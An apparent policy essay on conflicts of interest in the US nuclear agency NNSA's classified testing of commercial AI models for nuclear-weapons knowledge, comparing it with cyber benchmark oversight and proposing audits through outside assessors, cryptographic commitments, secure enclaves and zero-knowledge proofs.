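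NNSA wants to use the same kind of models that it tests. In August 2025, it announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year (NNSA, 2025). The computer's uses include studying how plutonium ages. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the agency, said the partnership would help all three weapons laboratories with their "most pressing national security problems".

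Since then, AI has become more important to NNSA's own plans. The agency has issued a request for information asking what companies could offer on AI in weapons work. The Genesis Mission made AI at the laboratories a presidential priority, and NNSA (2026) presents the Aires Tide test vehicle as the mission's first tangible demonstration. It says developing the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than it would have been with traditional manufacturing.

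In another memorandum, signed in June 2026, Trump told the Secretary of Energy to apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission and to support an AI "test range". *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical specialists in government, names the three weapons laboratories as possible sites for more classified evaluation. The laboratories could therefore become both the main users of commercial models in nuclear weapons work and the main judges of whether those models are dangerous.

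Nobody has shown that this has biased a test. But a laboratory that relied on a model would be worse off if a bad result led the developer to restrict it or the government to have it switched off. Its managers might therefore prefer a mild report, even if they never told anyone to change a score. Bias could also exaggerate the danger, since an office that wants money for testing has a reason to find it.

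The two roles also require different behaviour from the model. A weapons designer wants the model to answer questions that a tester hopes the public version will refuse, and a designer used to a helpful model may come to see an alarming answer as normal.

In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Jacob Wentz warns that the laboratories' partnerships with AI companies create a different danger, because sensitive data will pass through more organisations, some of them poorly protected. Spies could then steal valuable data from a company without breaking into a laboratory. An intruder who only wanted commercial AI secrets might also appear to be spying on nuclear systems, and the United States might retaliate more strongly than it would for ordinary theft. Wentz recommends stronger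 security and more sharing of threat information, and he considers the partnerships valuable if the participants take security seriously.

As he describes the partnerships, the laboratories' supercomputers can produce scientific data that exist nowhere else, and AI companies need such data to train better models. A laboratory might therefore be testing a model that its own data had improved. It would know better than anyone what the model had learned, but it would also be checking its own decision to share the data.

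The best defence of the laboratories' double role as users and testers is that people learn how to test models by using them. According to NNSA, Los Alamos had worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing its models' reasoning before the models began running on Venado, and the laboratories already used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications. A physicist who works with a model every day learns how to phrase difficult problems and how to recognise when the model is making up an answer. Someone who saw the model only during tests might ask worse questions and underestimate its knowledge.

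This is a good reason to let users write questions but not control the scoring or the final report. NNSA already has some separation between testers and users. Its counterterrorism office leads the tests, while weapons designers are among the main users, but both answer to the same administrator.

NNSA could also measure the bias by having two panels mark the same 100 answers and telling only one panel that the answers came from a model its laboratory uses. If the panel that was told marked 6 answers as dangerous and the other marked 11, the difference might be due to chance. A similar gap across several models would be evidence that graders are more lenient with models their own laboratory uses.

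### A parallel from cyber testing

Critics have examined the government's classified cyber tests much more closely than NNSA's nuclear tests. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on early access to powerful models, does not cover nuclear knowledge, but it raises the same question of who checks a secret benchmark.

Under the order, three departments develop the benchmark together. The Defense Department acts through the National Security Agency, an electronic intelligence agency separate from NNSA. The benchmark is supposed to establish when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the government may ask to see early. The agency's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

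In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 Federation of American Scientists memo, Mingyan Liu objects that the director helps set the standard and then judges models against it. Nobody outside the process could catch an error, which might delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one escape review. Developers might also refuse to take part in a test they can't inspect.

The criticism is fair, though the director's power may sound more complete than it is. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security a share in developing the benchmark. The phrase "such a determination" is also ambiguous, because it could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model crosses it, or both. The order does allow the government to share its assessments with developers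 and researchers "as appropriate".

Other critics focus on what the public and Congress will learn. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Hickok also writes that nobody could obtain the criteria or results through a freedom of information request. The order can't remove GAO's existing legal powers or repeal the Freedom of Information Act, but classification would make both much harder to use. In August, the National Security Agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

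In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical details should be secret. She notes that export controls have long combined public thresholds with secret assessment methods, and proposes yearly statistics on the models reviewed and the length and outcome of each review. If the reviewers failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress.

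A similar duty could require NNSA to tell the inspector general whenever a developer released a model without adequately responding to a serious nuclear warning. The notice could remain secret, but at least one office besides NNSA and the developer would know about the warning.

NNSA combines even more roles than the National Security Agency does under the order. It writes the questions, employs or pays the experts who mark the answers, and decides what to tell the developer. The Department of Energy, which NNSA is part of, also decides what information about the tests is secret. But NNSA's results have no automatic legal effect. A mistaken warning would not place a model in an official category, although it could still persuade a developer to delay a release.

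### Would outside assessors work for nuclear tests?

The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which private organisations or universities run for a government sponsor. It suggests four centres with experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

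The agencies named in the order would still write the benchmark. A developer would give its model to one of the centres, which would test it on isolated computers and keep full records. For each standard, the centre would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The director of the National Security Agency would then use this report to make the final decision.

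The Federation of American Scientists estimates that this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. If that number stayed the same, each evaluation in later years would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million.

This proposal would not carry over directly to nuclear tests, because all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, including the three weapons laboratories, are already centres of this kind. In a sense, NNSA already uses the assessors that the Federation recommends. They do not depend on the developers for money, but their independence is limited because NNSA sponsors them and they want to use the models.

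The cyber proposal has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, sponsors all four of the suggested centres. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated", but considers them an improvement on leaving everything to one office. Its separate proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, names two strengths of such centres: a long partnership that aligns them with their sponsor, and an independent status that lets them be objective. When a centre checks its sponsor's own work, that alignment may make it less objective.

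A centre with a different sponsor could still do part of the job. Lincoln Laboratory's staff probably couldn't judge an answer about weapons design, even with clearances, but they could check whether NNSA had tried hard enough to get answers out of the model, used a large enough sample and written a report that matched the marks. The weapons laboratories could review each other's judgements on physics, as they already do for weapons. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which wrote one of the open nuclear tests, is another possibility. Its main sponsor is the Office of Science, though that office is in the same department as NNSA.

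The extra step would take time, and a nuclear evaluation alone could use up the 30 days of early access under the June 2026 order. An outside centre could instead review NNSA's method once a year and check a random sample of completed tests. This could find a fault that would otherwise affect every later test, though it would not stop a bad decision about one release.

### Sealing the test plan in advance

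Some checks could work without giving the checker access to secrets. The easiest is a cryptographic commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. It uses a hash function, a program that turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same digest or recover an unpredictable file from its digest.

NNSA could use one to show that it had not changed a test after seeing the answers:

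1. Before the test, it writes down the questions, the marking rules and the result that would trigger a warning.
2. It adds a long random number to the file, computes the digest and gives the digest to GAO.
3. After the test, a cleared auditor receives the file, computes the digest again and compares the two.

The secret random number in the file prevents outsiders from guessing the plan. Without it, outsiders who knew that the plan was one of 1,000 possible versions could compute all 1,000 digests and see which one matched.

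NNSA could also make a separate digest for each question, so an auditor wouldn't have to read the whole test. If NNSA secretly replaced 15 of 300 questions after seeing the model's answers, an auditor who checked 30 at random would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one replacement.

A commitment proves only that a particular plan existed by a certain date, not that the plan was good or that NNSA followed it. Testers could try the questions on the model first, then seal a plan they knew would give the result they wanted. For a proprietary model, GAO could prevent this by requiring the digest before the developer delivered the model. Testers could also seal several plans and later open only the one that made the results look best, so GAO would have to keep a numbered list and ask about every entry.

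### Testing inside a sealed computer

A secure enclave is a part of a computer designed to keep its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. The hardware can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running inside.

In a nuclear test, the developer would encrypt its model and NNSA would encrypt its questions. The enclave would receive the keys only after both sides had confirmed that it was running the agreed program. The program would then run the questions through the model inside the enclave. NNSA would not get a copy of the model that someone could steal, and the developer would not see the questions.

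Marking the answers is harder, because the most important ones need expert judgement and would have to leave the enclave for cleared experts to read. A program inside the enclave might be able to mark questions with short, fixed answers, such as numbers, and then only a total would have to come out.

The attestation could show that the agreed program had run, and the program could record a digest of the model it used. An auditor could then check that NNSA had used the same model in two successive tests, or that the developer had supplied the version it promised. To check that the public gets the same model, the auditor would need a matching attestation from the developer's computers.

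All of this requires trusting the company that made the chip and the people who checked the program. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, sometimes with physical access to the machine. NNSA would probably insist on keeping the machine in its own building, which protects the questions but gives a dishonest tester more opportunity to attack the model. A classification official would still have to approve any total the program produced.

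### What warhead inspectors can teach

Arms control inspectors face a similar problem when they must confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In their method, inspectors send neutrons through the object and count how many reach each detector. The counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count that hides them. Suppose a genuine warhead adds 300 counts at one position and the owner starts that detector at 700. The inspector sees a total of 1,000 and learns nothing about the 300. A fake that added 450 would produce 1,150, and the inspector could tell from the different total that it wasn't genuine.

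The owner could cheat by starting the detector at 550 to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector also brings in a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and randomly chooses which of the two loaded detectors to use on each object. An owner who has prepared one detector for the fake is caught half the time. After ten independent rounds, the chance of escaping is 1 in 1,024.

A model test has no equivalent of the reference warhead, because nobody has a test that everyone accepts as correct. Zero-knowledge proofs could still check the reporting. Suppose NNSA gave GAO a digest of all its marks and reported 9 dangerous answers out of 150. NNSA could attach a proof that the marks behind the digest add up to 9, and an auditor with no clearance could verify the proof without seeing the marks.

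In principle, a similar proof could show that a particular model had produced a set of sealed answers. For the largest models this would take far more computing than running the model, so an enclave is more practical for now. Neither kind of proof could show that the experts had marked the answers correctly. If an expert had marked a dangerous answer as harmless, the sum would still be correct, and only another expert with access to the same secrets could find the mistake.
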